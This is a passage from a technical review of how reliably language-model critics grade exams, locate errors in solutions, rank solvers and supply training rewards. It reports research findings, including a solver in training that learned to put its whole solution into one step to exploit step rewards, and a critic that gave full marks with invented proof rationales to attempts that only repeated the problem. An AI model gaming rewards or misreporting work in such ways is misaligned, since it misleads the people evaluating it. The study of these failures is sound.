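chance that all 14 decisions are right = 0.933¹⁴ ≈ 38%.

That is as often as Qwen and Gemini matched the expert. If all the wrong decisions favour the student, the critic is off by two or more points 24% of the time, close to Qwen's 26.3%. So 94% and 38% don't necessarily reflect very different accuracy on each decision. The model is too simple to predict how often the largest errors occur, though. It predicts a difference of five or more points in about 0.2% of answers, but Qwen was off by that much in 1.8%, probably because one decision about credit after an error can affect many points at once.

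The circuit solutions show the same effect with the critic and the solver held fixed. GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts about whether there was any mistake on 89.5% of solutions, more often than the teaching assistant did. On the harder question of the exact deductions, it agreed with them on 74.5%, less often than the teaching assistant.

Matching a final answer isn't always easy either. On one algebra question, people marked 16.8% of the answers as correct, while GPT-4.1-nano accepted 20% and GPT-4o accepted 45%, even though GPT-4o had the correct result. So despite the 94% average, a critic would be badly misleading on some questions, and the larger critic isn't always the safer choice.

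### Marking with yes-or-no criteria

The largest recent study of students' work avoids asking the critic for a total. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, used 1,752 handwritten scripts from the June 2026 entrance exam for engineering students at UCLouvain, a Belgian university. Their system works as follows:

1. Instructors' marking notes become a list of explicit criteria, each worth a fixed number of points.
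2. The researchers test the wording on four or five scripts per question and adjust it.
3. The critic sees an image of one answer, decides whether it meets each criterion, and writes a justification.
4. Ordinary software adds up the points.

In one example, a model trying to solve sin²(4x) + cos⁴(2x) = 1 reaches cos²(2x) = 1/3 but takes only the positive square root. The critic withholds the 2 points for solving that case but gives half a point for writing out the set of solutions, for a total of 6 out of 8. The criteria specify which later work still earns credit after a mistake, so the critic has less room to apply its own policy.

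Gemini 3.8 Flash came close to the human marks in all four subjects. The correlation between its totals and the human totals ranged from 0.92 to 0.97, and its average error ranged from 4.7% to 7.1% of the available points. For 85% to 92% of scripts, it agreed with the human graders on whether the student had scored at least half marks. Human graders' mistakes caused some of the largest disagreements. In several cases, a grader had clicked "100% correct" for a blank answer instead of the neighbouring "question not answered".

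These results sound far better than those of RealMath-Eval, but the average errors are similar. For whole-number marks, the average error is the share of answers off by at least 1 point, plus the share off by at least 2, and so on. For Qwen 3.5 Plus on students' answers, the published shares give

0.621 + 0.263 + 0.112 + 0.040 + 0.018 ≈ 1.05 points,

or slightly more if some errors exceed 5 points. On a 14-point question, that is about 7.5%. The Belgian figures are for exams of three or four questions, where errors on different questions partly cancel, so the critic's average error on a single question may be just as large. Explicit criteria may still help, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show by how much.

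Changing the critic made a large difference in some subjects. GLM 5.3 Flash, a compact open model, had an average error of 6.0% in geometry, close to Gemini's 4.7%. In calculus, its average error was 11.8%, against Gemini's 5.6%, and its marks were too high by an average of 9.7% of the scale. Its justifications suggest that it tended to accept steps that looked like the right formula without checking them, and explicit criteria don't prevent this leniency if the critic can't determine whether a student has met them.

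Gemini's marks were also fairly stable. Over four runs of the geometry exam, 49% of students received the same total every time, and 94.7% always scored on the same side of half marks. Marks varied most on the criteria for a written geometry proof, where the critic had to decide whether an argument was sufficient. Schaus developed the marking software. The study has no second human marking, so we don't know how closely two people would have agreed.

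Yu and colleagues also compared critics with the teaching assistants who normally do the marking, using 3,945 answers from calculus quizzes. GPT-4.1-mini gave 0.40 points less than the teaching assistants on average. Depending on the quiz, 68% to 86% of its marks were within one point of theirs, which is a loose standard when a question may be worth only 3 points. In a separate review, people judged 10.7% of its evaluations to be incorrect. Besides misreading handwriting, it penalized valid methods that the marking scheme didn't list and was lenient towards wrong reasoning that followed the expected steps.

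Studies differ in how much marking they left to people. In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025) had GPT-5 mark a large first-year exam and sent doubtful cases to people. They had to leave about 70% of the items to human graders to reach human-level accuracy on the rest. Sun and colleagues sent only 3% to 4% of circuit solutions to a person and had GPT-5.1 re-mark others after a search for transcription errors. Agreement on exact deductions rose from 67–70% to 74–76%, still below the 81% that the teaching assistant had reached on the other part of the dataset.

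## Physics solutions in which experts disagree about where the error is

Two people who mark the same exam answer usually agree. In RealMath-Eval, they agreed on 82% of the answers that were marked twice. It is much harder to agree on which step of an argument goes wrong first. Yeadon and colleagues measured this in September 2026 on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions with short answers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were right throughout, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a false step along the way.

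The researchers closely checked 99 questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. They corrected the reference answer for 14 of the 79 questions they kept.

### How often the labels agreed

In a pilot, six annotators watched a training video and independently labelled 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% of the time on whether there was an error. They placed the error at the same step only 43.4% of the time, and within one step of each other 64.3% of the time. The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a solver tries an approach and drops it.

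For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, two language models labelled all 237. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 argued against it, and Claude replied. Claude then read an independent label from GPT-5.5 and gave a final verdict.

The physicists and the models agreed on 95.6% of final answers, and for 79.3% of solutions they agreed on whether there was an error. When both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choice. Judging from the published counts, that 51.4% is probably 19 of 37 solutions, so the true rate could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower.

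The lead author settled the disputes over 42 solutions without seeing which side had proposed which label. These included 16 of the 24 solutions that have a right answer but a false step. Hiding the source prevents favouritism, but the labels for most of those 24 still reflect one person's judgment.

### How the critics did

Eight other models then looked for the first error without seeing the reference answer.

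| Critic | Acceptance | Detection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.1% | 72.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.2% | 76.9% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K3 (low reasoning) | 89.9% | 38.9% | 64.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83.7% | 42.6% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73.6% | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.0% | 67.6% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.8% | 97.2% | 52.5% |

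DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged nearly everything, although it had graded Olympiad proofs well in Grayzel's study when it had a reference solution. On average, the critics named the labelled step in 26.1% of the flawed solutions, an earlier step in 14.7% and a later one in 20.9%, and missed the error in the remaining 38.3%.

The published rates imply that the critics flagged about 65% of the solutions with a wrong answer, 52% of the 24 flawed solutions with a right answer, and about a third of the fully correct solutions. Their balanced accuracy among solutions with a right answer was 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

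But most of the errors in those 24 solutions were harmless. Eight were in an abandoned approach or were later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips that didn't affect the result. Only two undermined the argument. In one of these, the question asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute is fitted. The solver correctly answered "down", but only because the amplitude falls, which is a different property. If the labelling rule had counted only errors that the answer depends on, the group would have had 2 solutions instead of 24.

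### What the answer key adds

Giving the critics the correct answer raised their mean balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%. Nearly all the extra detection came from solutions with a wrong answer, where the rate rose by about 30 points. On the 24 right-answer cases it fell from about 52% to 44%, a change small enough to be chance. A program that only compared final answers would detect all 83 wrong-answer solutions and none of the 24, and would accept all 130 correct ones. Its balanced accuracy would be

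(83/107 + 130/130) / 2 ≈ 88.8%,

higher than the critics' average, without reading any of the reasoning.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the critics false answers and described these answers as correct. When the false answer was the solver's own wrong answer, the share of flawed solutions that the critics flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer. In 177 cases, a critic had found the exact error without being given any answer. When given the solver's wrong answer, the critics accepted the solution in 98 of these cases, compared with 2 when given the true answer.

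A false answer key also led critics to flag more correct solutions, raising the share flagged by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9% of the new flags, the critic blamed a step in the reasoning instead of the conclusion. Since 16 of the 99 questions had faulty keys, this could easily happen on a real benchmark.

### Why the exact step is hard to agree on

An early false claim may have no visible effect until much later. In an example that Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators, a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R. The solver uses 2R consistently from then on. Step 7 contains a separate mistake, which determines the wrong numerical answer. Step 2 is the first error under the rules, but a grader looking for the cause of the wrong answer would name step 7.

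Studies of AI agents, whose logs can run to hundreds of steps, often separate these meanings. *Failure as a Process* (2026) marks the decisive error, the point after which the agent does not recover, and the first visible sign of trouble. In one example, the decisive error is at step 4 and becomes visible at step 14. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace 88 failed runs to their earliest relevant fault. In 37 runs, that fault came before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. Both labels can be right, because the human labellers marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

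Human labellers also disagree when they use the same definition. For *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), graduate students looked for the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. In 310 pairs of labels, the two students chose the same step 40.3% of the time, but chose steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. Agreement can be better, as two annotators of coding-agent logs for *TrajAudit* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.78 on a similar task.

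How a solution is divided into steps also affects whether graders agree. If a solver chooses a wrong formula in one step and applies it in the next, two graders may name different steps for the same mistake, but they will agree if both operations are in one step. Yeadon and colleagues told solvers to write one logical operation per step, while other researchers have a model divide the solution into steps again. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that the field has no principled way to decide where one logical thought ends and another begins.

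Graders also differ on how much a solver must explain. In a problem from *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), two identical balls at temperatures T and 2T come into contact. The solver correctly calculated the total entropy change as mc ln(9/8), using a standard formula for each ball. GPT-5.2 gave the step half credit because the solver hadn't described the reversible process behind the formula. A human expert gave full credit because the formula already follows from such a process. The physics wasn't in dispute, so whether GPT-5.2's verdict counts as a mistake depends on a convention about how much explanation a solution needs.

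### Tracing a visible error back to its origin

A critic that reads forward tends to stop where an error becomes visible. To find its origin, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, propose a method named PRO, which needs no training:

1. The critic checks whether each step follows from the problem and the steps already accepted, and whether the next step can rest on it.
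2. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the critic splits it and the next step into smaller moves and checks those.
3. The earliest step that still fails marks where the error becomes visible.
4. The critic lists up to five possible origins, rewrites each one to see whether the repair removes the conflict, and chooses the most plausible.

The table compares PRO with GoV, a method that checks only forward. Each cell gives the acceptance rate and then the location accuracy, both in percent. The GSM8K solutions are the 400 from ProcessBench. Half of the 450 medical solutions contain a planted error.

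| Critic | GSM8K: GoV | GSM8K: PRO | Medical: GoV | Medical: PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94.8 / 68.1 | 94.3 / 68.1 | 81.8 / 27.6 | 71.1 / 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.4 / 71.0 | 90.7 / 76.8 | 80.4 / 28.9 | 72.4 / 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.3 / 79.7 | 95.3 / 80.7 | 59.1 / 33.8 | 48.9 / 42.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.3 / 68.6 | 92.8 / 70.5 | 88.4 / 12.4 | 86.7 / 27.1 |

On GSM8K, PRO's average gain in balanced F1 over GoV is less than one point, which could be chance. On the medical solutions, it located 8 to 15 points more of the errors, but every critic also accepted fewer correct solutions. The clearest support comes from a structured addition task of adjustable depth, where PRO was slightly worse than GoV at depth 2 (98.4 against 99.4) and clearly better at depth 8 (56.5 against 46.6). This fits the explanation because in a longer chain there can be more steps between an error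 and its first visible effect.

PRO needs its tracing stage to locate errors accurately. With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, removing that stage lowered location accuracy from 68.1% to 44.9%, below the 56.3% that the critic reached without any of PRO's three additions. The extra checks find more signs of an error, but on their own they don't show where it began.

In one medical example, about a boy with diabetes, step 2 commits too early to an unsupported claim about the cause. Steps 3 and 4 look plausible, but step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a diuretic. GoV marked step 5 as the error, while PRO marked step 2, where the error had been planted. But if the claim in step 2 is plausible but unsupported, a grader following the rules of Yeadon and colleagues wouldn't count it as an error and would mark step 5, as GoV did.

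### Human agreement as a ceiling

Expert annotators named the same step only 43.4% of the time, so a critic that misses the labelled step may have made a mistake or may have chosen another defensible step. An exact-match score counts both as failures. A critic could still score above 43.4%, because mistakes by either annotator lower that figure.

A simple model, which *TripScore* (2025) applies to ratings of travel plans, separates them. Suppose that each solution has one true first error among K steps, that each annotator finds it with probability r, and that wrong choices fall evenly on the other steps. Then

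agreement between two annotators = r² + (1 − r)² / (K − 1).

With ten steps, 43.4% agreement gives r ≈ 0.65. A perfect critic would therefore match one annotator's labels about 65% of the time. A critic that found the true step half the time would match them about 34% of the time:

0.5 × 0.65 + (0.5 × 0.35) / 9 ≈ 0.34.

These figures are rough because some solutions may have no single true error step, and because two annotators can make the same tempting mistake, in which case r is lower. Several sources also contributed to the labels behind the critics' 26.1%, so those labels should be more reliable than one annotator's.

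Ambiguity explains only part of that low score. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the labelling models and the final label all gave the same step, the critics' location accuracy was still only 38.2%. Those errors are probably also easier to find, so not all of the 12-point improvement is due to better labels.

### Allowing a miss of one step

One remedy is to accept any step within one of the label, but this also makes lucky guesses more common. Take flawed solutions of ten steps, with the first error equally likely to be anywhere. A random guess is exactly right 10% of the time. It is within one step 28% of the time, because three steps count as correct when the error is in the middle and two when it is at either end. Yeadon and colleagues correct for this with a skill score:

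skill = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

The three critics in this table are invented.

| Critic | Exact | Within one step | Skill, exact | Skill, within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 10% | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| Knows a third of the errors, guesses the rest | 40% | 52% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Exact on 40%, one step off on another 30% | 40% | 70% | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The second and third critics have the same exact-match score, but only the third tends to be close when it is wrong. Its skill rises under the looser rule, while the second critic's 12-point gain is due entirely to chance.

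The real critics resemble the second one. Counting answers within one step as correct raised their average from 26.1% to 37.2%, but their skill hardly changed, from 0.199 to 0.201. The annotators in the pilot look more like the third. If their solutions had about ten steps, agreement of 43.4% and 64.3% corresponds to skill of 0.37 and 0.50. So a one-step tolerance makes sense as an allowance for human disagreement, but the higher average it gives these critics doesn't show that they were nearly right.

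The same tolerance makes guessing far more successful on short solutions. In a five-step solution, a random guess would land within one step of the error 52% of the time. Flawed GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench average 5.3 steps, so this tolerance would make them nearly useless for testing whether a model can locate errors.

Another option is to score only whether a solution contains an error, and not where it is. *How2Everything* (2026), which tests how-to instructions, checks only whether a critical failure exists, because annotators agreed less when they also had to locate it. But a critic then gets credit even when it objects to the wrong thing. On the flawed physics solutions, more than half of the critics' flags were on a step other than the labelled one.

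### Discarding the disputed solutions

Most benchmark builders discard solutions on which annotators disagree. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions for ProcessBench, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discarded about 15% for *LSR-Ben*, which covers logic and science. All three annotators agreed on 87.2% of LSR-Ben's 392 physics solutions. That is about twice the exact agreement in the physics pilot, but LSR-Ben annotators who disagreed had up to two rounds to read each other's reasons and change their labels. Discussion can reveal an error that someone overlooked, though it can also make people give in.

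Discarding disputed solutions makes a benchmark's labels more trustworthy but also makes the benchmark easier. The critics located 38.2% of the errors in the 19 physics solutions on which experts agreed, which implies about 23% in the other 88 flawed ones, though some of those had no label from a physicist and so were not disputed. A benchmark made only of agreed cases would considerably overstate how well the same critics would do in use, where nobody removes the ambiguous solutions first. It would also lose a larger share of the hard problems than of the easy ones, as ProcessBench may have done.

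The bias is worse if a model's own failures determine which items people review. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but only those that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Removing flawed questions cut the set from 202 to 116, and the model's score as a solver rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. If the model had scored zero on all 86 removed questions, removing them would by itself have raised its score to

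0.473 × 202 / 116 ≈ 82%,

whether or not the questions were flawed. The physicists had good reasons for their exclusions, but they didn't look for equally flawed questions among those the model had answered "correctly". Zheng and colleagues avoided this bias by discarding disputed solutions on the basis of human votes, before they tested any critics.

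## Changing the critic: effects on scores, rankings and trained models

Researchers often use a critic to compare solvers rather than to check individual solutions. The critic judges many solutions by each solver, and the share it accepts becomes the solver's score. Averaging reduces random noise, but not a critic's tendency to accept or reject too many solutions.

Let p be the share of a solver's solutions that are correct, a the critic's acceptance rate and d its detection rate. The critic accepts correct solutions at the rate a and flawed ones at the rate 1 − d, so the score it reports is

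r = a × p + (1 − d) × (1 − p).

Suppose a critic accepts 97% of correct solutions and detects 15% of flawed ones, close to Qwen2.5-72B's rates for single steps on Hard2Verify. Two solvers that get 60% and 70% of their solutions right then receive nearly the same score:

- 0.97 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 92.2%
- 0.97 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 93.4%

The critic multiplies every gap between solvers by a + d − 1, which is 0.12 here. This factor, called Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it is 0 for a critic that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. GPT-5's rates for Hard2Verify steps give a J of 0.73, which would reduce the ten-point gap to 7.3 points.

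An imperfect critic overstates the accuracy of weak solvers and understates that of strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the crossover point as (1 − d) / (2 − a − d), where a is the share of correct solutions the critic accepts and d is the share of flawed solutions it rejects. A critic that wrongly accepts 30% of flawed solutions and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones overstates solvers below 75% accuracy and understates those above it. For the lenient critic in the earlier example, the crossover is at 97%, so it overstates the accuracy of almost every solver.

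### Correcting the score

Anyone who knows a and d can solve the equation for p:

p = (r + d − 1) / (a + d − 1).

For the first solver, the formula gives (0.922 + 0.15 − 1) / 0.12 = 0.60, which is the true share. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on imperfect diagnostic tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language models. In practice, researchers have to estimate a and d from solutions that both people and the critic have judged.

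Any error in those estimates grows when the formula divides it by J. With n solutions judged by the critic alone, and m₁ correct and m₀ flawed solutions labelled by people as well, the variance of the corrected score is about

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × d(1 − d)/m₀ + p² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / J².

The table applies this to a solver that gets 70% right, when the critic judges a very large number of solutions and people label 100 correct and 100 flawed ones.

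| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Lenient critic (a = 0.97, d = 0.15), corrected | ±26 points |
| Critic with GPT-5's rates (a = 0.944, d = 0.787), corrected | ±5 points |
| No critic, people label 200 random solutions | ±6 points |

With the lenient critic, the researchers would do far better to use the human labels alone. Even the good critic barely improves on those labels. Lee and colleagues work out which combinations of a, d and p make the correction worthwhile. They also suggest labelling about ten solutions of each kind first, then using the rest of the labelling budget on the kind that adds more uncertainty.

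Estimating a and d once and reusing them for many solvers would save more. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the solvers differ in how often they are right, as long as the critic's verdict depends only on whether a solution is correct. Real critics often violate that condition because they miss a larger share of errors when the solver is strong.

### When the critic's error rates differ between solvers

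In this invented example, solver A is better, but solver B's mistakes are harder to notice.

| | Solver A | Solver B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 70.0% | 65.0% | +5.0 |
| Critic's acceptance rate | 95% | 95% | |
| Critic's detection rate | 60% | 30% | |
| Score reported by the critic | 78.5% | 86.3% | −7.8 |
| Corrected with A's rates for both | 70.0% | 84.1% | −14.1 |
| Corrected with each solver's own rates | 70.0% | 65.0% | +5.0 |

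The critic ranks the solvers in the wrong order, and correcting both scores with A's rates nearly doubles the false gap. Correcting every solver's score with the same rates can't fix a ranking, because it applies the same linear formula to each score. If J is positive, that formula preserves the order and only widens the gaps.

Fiedler (2026) observed this in a test with real models, reported in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The solvers, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. The table gives J for each pair of critic and solver.

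| Subject | Critic | J on Gemma 3 12B | J on Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Mistral Large was close to guessing when it judged Gemma's biology answers. In biology, a correction with shared rates produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. The raw scores could also mislead, even in mathematics. The solvers' true accuracy there differed by 0.3 points, but Mistral Large's verdicts put them 4.6 points apart in the opposite direction.

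Fiedler also simulated two solvers with a true gap of 5 points. When J was 0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared rates gave a worse estimate of the gap than no correction at all. A method called PPI++ stayed comparatively accurate. It starts from human labels on a sample of each solver's own solutions:

estimate = share people accept in the sample + λ × (share the critic accepts overall − share it accepts in the sample).

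In this method, the critic only adjusts for the sample being slightly easier or harder than the rest. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so λ is near zero when the critic is uninformative. But it needs a separate set of human labels for every solver.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each solver, with its margin of error, before trusting a corrected comparison. This check requires human labels for every solver, which undoes much of the labeling work that shared rates were meant to save. Even a near-zero difference in J isn't enough to make the comparison trustworthy, because two critics' rates can differ in ways that leave J unchanged, and a small remaining bias can still decide a close comparison.

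### Relabelling 60,000 steps

Some studies have no human labels and use one model's verdicts as the truth. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems and criticise each of its steps as it went. To test the criticism, they had GPT-5-mini label the steps. They then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, relabel more than 60,000 steps from solutions to the 2024 AIME, an American competition.

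The two models agreed on 88.1% of the steps, but GPT-5-mini called 19.2% of them wrong and Claude only 10.1%. The published rates imply this breakdown:

| | Claude: correct | Claude: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini: correct | 79.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-mini: wrong | 10.5% | 8.7% |

Claude accepted more than half of the steps that GPT-5-mini had flagged. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.53, much lower than the raw agreement. Xu and colleagues write that GPT-5-mini almost never misses an error that Claude flags, but it missed about one in seven of these errors.

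Changing the labels hardly affected the small critic's main score. The last column below follows from the other published rates.

| Source of the labels | Acceptance | Detection | Balanced F1 | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 61.3% | 71.0 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.1% | 64.4% | 71.4 | 27% |

Balanced F1 changed by 0.4 points, but the share of the critic's flags that were correct fell from about half to about a quarter. The choice of reference model matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to follow up those flags.

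The choice of labeller could also affect rankings. With GPT-5-mini supplying all the labels, the small critic averaged a balanced F1 of 67.4 over five sets of problems, compared with 65.9 for the best of seven process reward models. The small critic was first trained on critiques by GPT-5, a related model, so it might have picked up tendencies that GPT-5-mini shares. Its steady score under Claude's labels is some evidence against that, but Xu and colleagues rescored only their own critic, and on only one of the five sets. We therefore don't know whether it would still rank first with a different labeller.

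### The same proofs under different graders

In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues tested several critics on 90 proofs that people had graded from 0 to 7. The paper is mainly about training a 4-billion-parameter solver on another model's reasoning, after a third model has cut out the failed parts and inserted hints. Measuring the effect of that training required grades for thousands of Olympiad-level proofs.

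| Critic | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B, one grade | 0.563 |
| Nemotron, average of five grades | 0.726 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.742 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.766 |
| Average of all three critics | 0.803 |

Nemotron's single grades are noisy. If its five grades are equally reliable, the rise from 0.563 to 0.726 when they are averaged implies that two of its grades for the same proof correlate at only about 0.5. Averaging more grades could raise the 0.726 to about 0.79 at most. With 90 proofs, the difference between the two Gemini models is too small to rank them by correlation.

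Correlation also ignores a constant difference in leniency. On the same proofs with the same marking schemes, Gemini 2.5 gave 0.34 points more than Gemini 3.1 on average. It gave partial credit to work that Gemini 3.1 scored at zero, and it gave full marks less often. The human grades were closer to those of Gemini 3.1.

The 0.34-point difference between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.1 as graders is almost twice the effect under study. The repaired training data raised the solver's average grade by 0.18, from 0.97 to 1.15. If Gemini 2.5 had graded the old solver and Gemini 3.1 the new one, that gain could have appeared as a loss of about 0.16. With the graders swapped, it could have appeared as a gain of 0.52. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore used the same three critics for every solver.

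Even that didn't ensure that the solvers were treated equally. Some attempts consisted only of the problem statement, repeated for up to 145,000 characters. Nemotron gave these attempts 7 out of 7 on all five draws, with rationales that described a complete proof, in one case a "rigorous synthetic geometry proof". Averaging the draws couldn't correct this error because it occurred in every one.

Almost all of these attempts came from one version of the solver, which gave it an undeserved advantage over the others. The 90 test proofs included no such attempts, so the comparison with human grades couldn't have revealed the problem. Mahdavi and colleagues added a rule that uses Gemini 3.1's grade alone when Nemotron's is the highest of the three and the grades are at least 4 points apart. The rule applied to 53 of 7,199 attempts, including 25 by the affected solver. It changed average grades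 by at most 0.04, but had a larger effect on scores based on the best of several attempts, where one false 7 can decide the result.

### Why agreement between models is weaker evidence

Two poor critics can agree most of the time. Take two copies of the lenient critic from the start of this section, each of which misses 85% of flawed solutions, and suppose their mistakes are independent. If 60% of the solutions are correct, the chance that they agree is

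0.6 × (0.97² + 0.03²) + 0.4 × (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 86%.

The low kappa, about 0.05, shows this. But kappa doesn't show whether two critics miss the same errors. If their verdicts are identical, kappa is 1 even though each critic detects only 15% of the flawed solutions.

Critics probably share many errors. Nemotron's grades correlated with Gemini's at about 0.8, more strongly than either critic's grades correlated with people's (0.73 and 0.75). If the human grades were exact and the critics' errors independent, the correlation between the critics would be only about 0.73 × 0.75 ≈ 0.55. Noise in the human grades would explain some of the difference. The critics also used the same marking schemes, so a fault in a scheme could cause them all to make the same errors.

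When Claude and GPT-5-mini give similar results as critics, the finding doesn't depend on the quirks of one model. It could still depend on an error that both make, because language models learn from similar text and some learn directly from one another's output. Only labels from outside the models could reveal such an error. People make mistakes too, and they often disagree about exactly which step is wrong, but they have less reason to make the same mistakes as the critic.

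### Step verdicts as a training signal

A critic used in training affects the solver as well as the score, because the solver learns to do whatever the critic rewards. In reinforcement learning, the solver attempts a problem several times, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. A reward for the final answer alone treats correct and incorrect steps in an attempt alike. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge the steps in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. The judge marked 18.2% of the steps wrong in solutions with a right answer, and 49.9% of the steps correct in solutions with a wrong answer.

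The method gives the critic a rubric for each problem. GPT-5, which is given the correct answer, writes the rubric by comparing its own successful and failed solutions. One problem is to find xy + 1/(xy), given x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4. Its rubric has the critic check whether the solver multiplied the equations and expanded the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, which gives the answer 10. The rubric also lists a likely mistake, leaving out the 2.

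The critic, gpt-oss-20B, decides whether the solution meets each item and which step the item concerns. Two of the authors checked 664 of these decisions and agreed with the critic on 89.3% of them (kappa 0.76). When both the critic and the authors named a step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. Repeated checks of the same solutions by the critic agreed on 98.3% of items.

The 80.7% is much higher than the 43.4% agreement between annotators in the physics study, but this task is easier. The rubric already describes what to look for, and Qwen3-8B's solutions averaged only about five steps, so a random choice would be right about a fifth of the time.

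Each verdict becomes a reward for the words of one step only. The method then compares that reward with the rewards for the same step number in the solver's other attempts:

adjusted reward = (reward − average over the attempts) / standard deviation over the attempts.

Comparing each score with the average across attempts removes the effect of a critic's general leniency, because a bonus given to every attempt raises the average by the same amount. A bias towards certain kinds of solution would remain. The comparison is also rough, since step 2 of one attempt may serve a different purpose from step 2 of another.

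The table shows the trained solvers' average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Final answer only (a method called DAPO) | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Rubric, one score per solution | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Rubric, one score per step | 72.5 | 75.8 |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding right answers, and step verdicts added 3 to 4 points over the single rubric score. Training with step verdicts also made the 8B solver less likely to get stuck correcting itself. On the 2025 AIME, it got stuck in 26.5% of its attempts, compared with 48.1% after training with one score per solution. The researchers counted these loops with fixed rules, such as more than 20 self-correcting phrases, so the counts don't depend on a critic's judgment.

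Their evidence for sounder reasoning is weaker. The share of AIME solutions with a right answer and no wrong step rose from 34.5% (10 of 29) to 46.7% (14 of 30), but the samples are small and a language model judged the steps.

Xie and colleagues then repeated the 8B solver's training with two other critics. The last column lists Minerva, a set of 272 science and mathematics questions, separately.

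| Critic | Average of six sets | Minerva | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 72.5 | 64.7 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70.9 | 66.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.0 | 58.5 | 73.5 |
| One score per solution, for comparison | 69.0 | 64.7 | 69.8 |

Training with any of the three critics gave better results than training with the single score, and the smallest critic, Qwen3-4B, trained as good a solver as the 30B one. Its solver did worse than the one trained with gpt-oss-20B, mostly because of Minerva. Differences of a point or two could also be chance, so the table doesn't show which critic is best. How the training used the verdicts mattered far more than which critic gave them. Without the comparison across attempts, accuracy dropped sharply to 56.8, as the solver learned to put its whole solution into one step.

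Training on step verdicts doesn't always help. When Xu and colleagues rewarded their small solver for steps that it accepted in its own critique, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, but its chance of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. They concluded that the gain wasn't robust. The solver had no rubric, and it could critique a hard step no better than it understood the problem.

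### Did a tiny critic train better models than a large one?

Stash's *The bottleneck is the critic, not the generator*, a summary of workshop papers, reports that models trained with a 0.6-billion-parameter critic scored 70.0, compared with 66.7 for those trained with a 14-billion-parameter critic. The abstract of the underlying paper, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, also gives 70.0 for the smaller critic, but gives 66.7 as the score of models trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1. The summary may have combined two separate comparisons.

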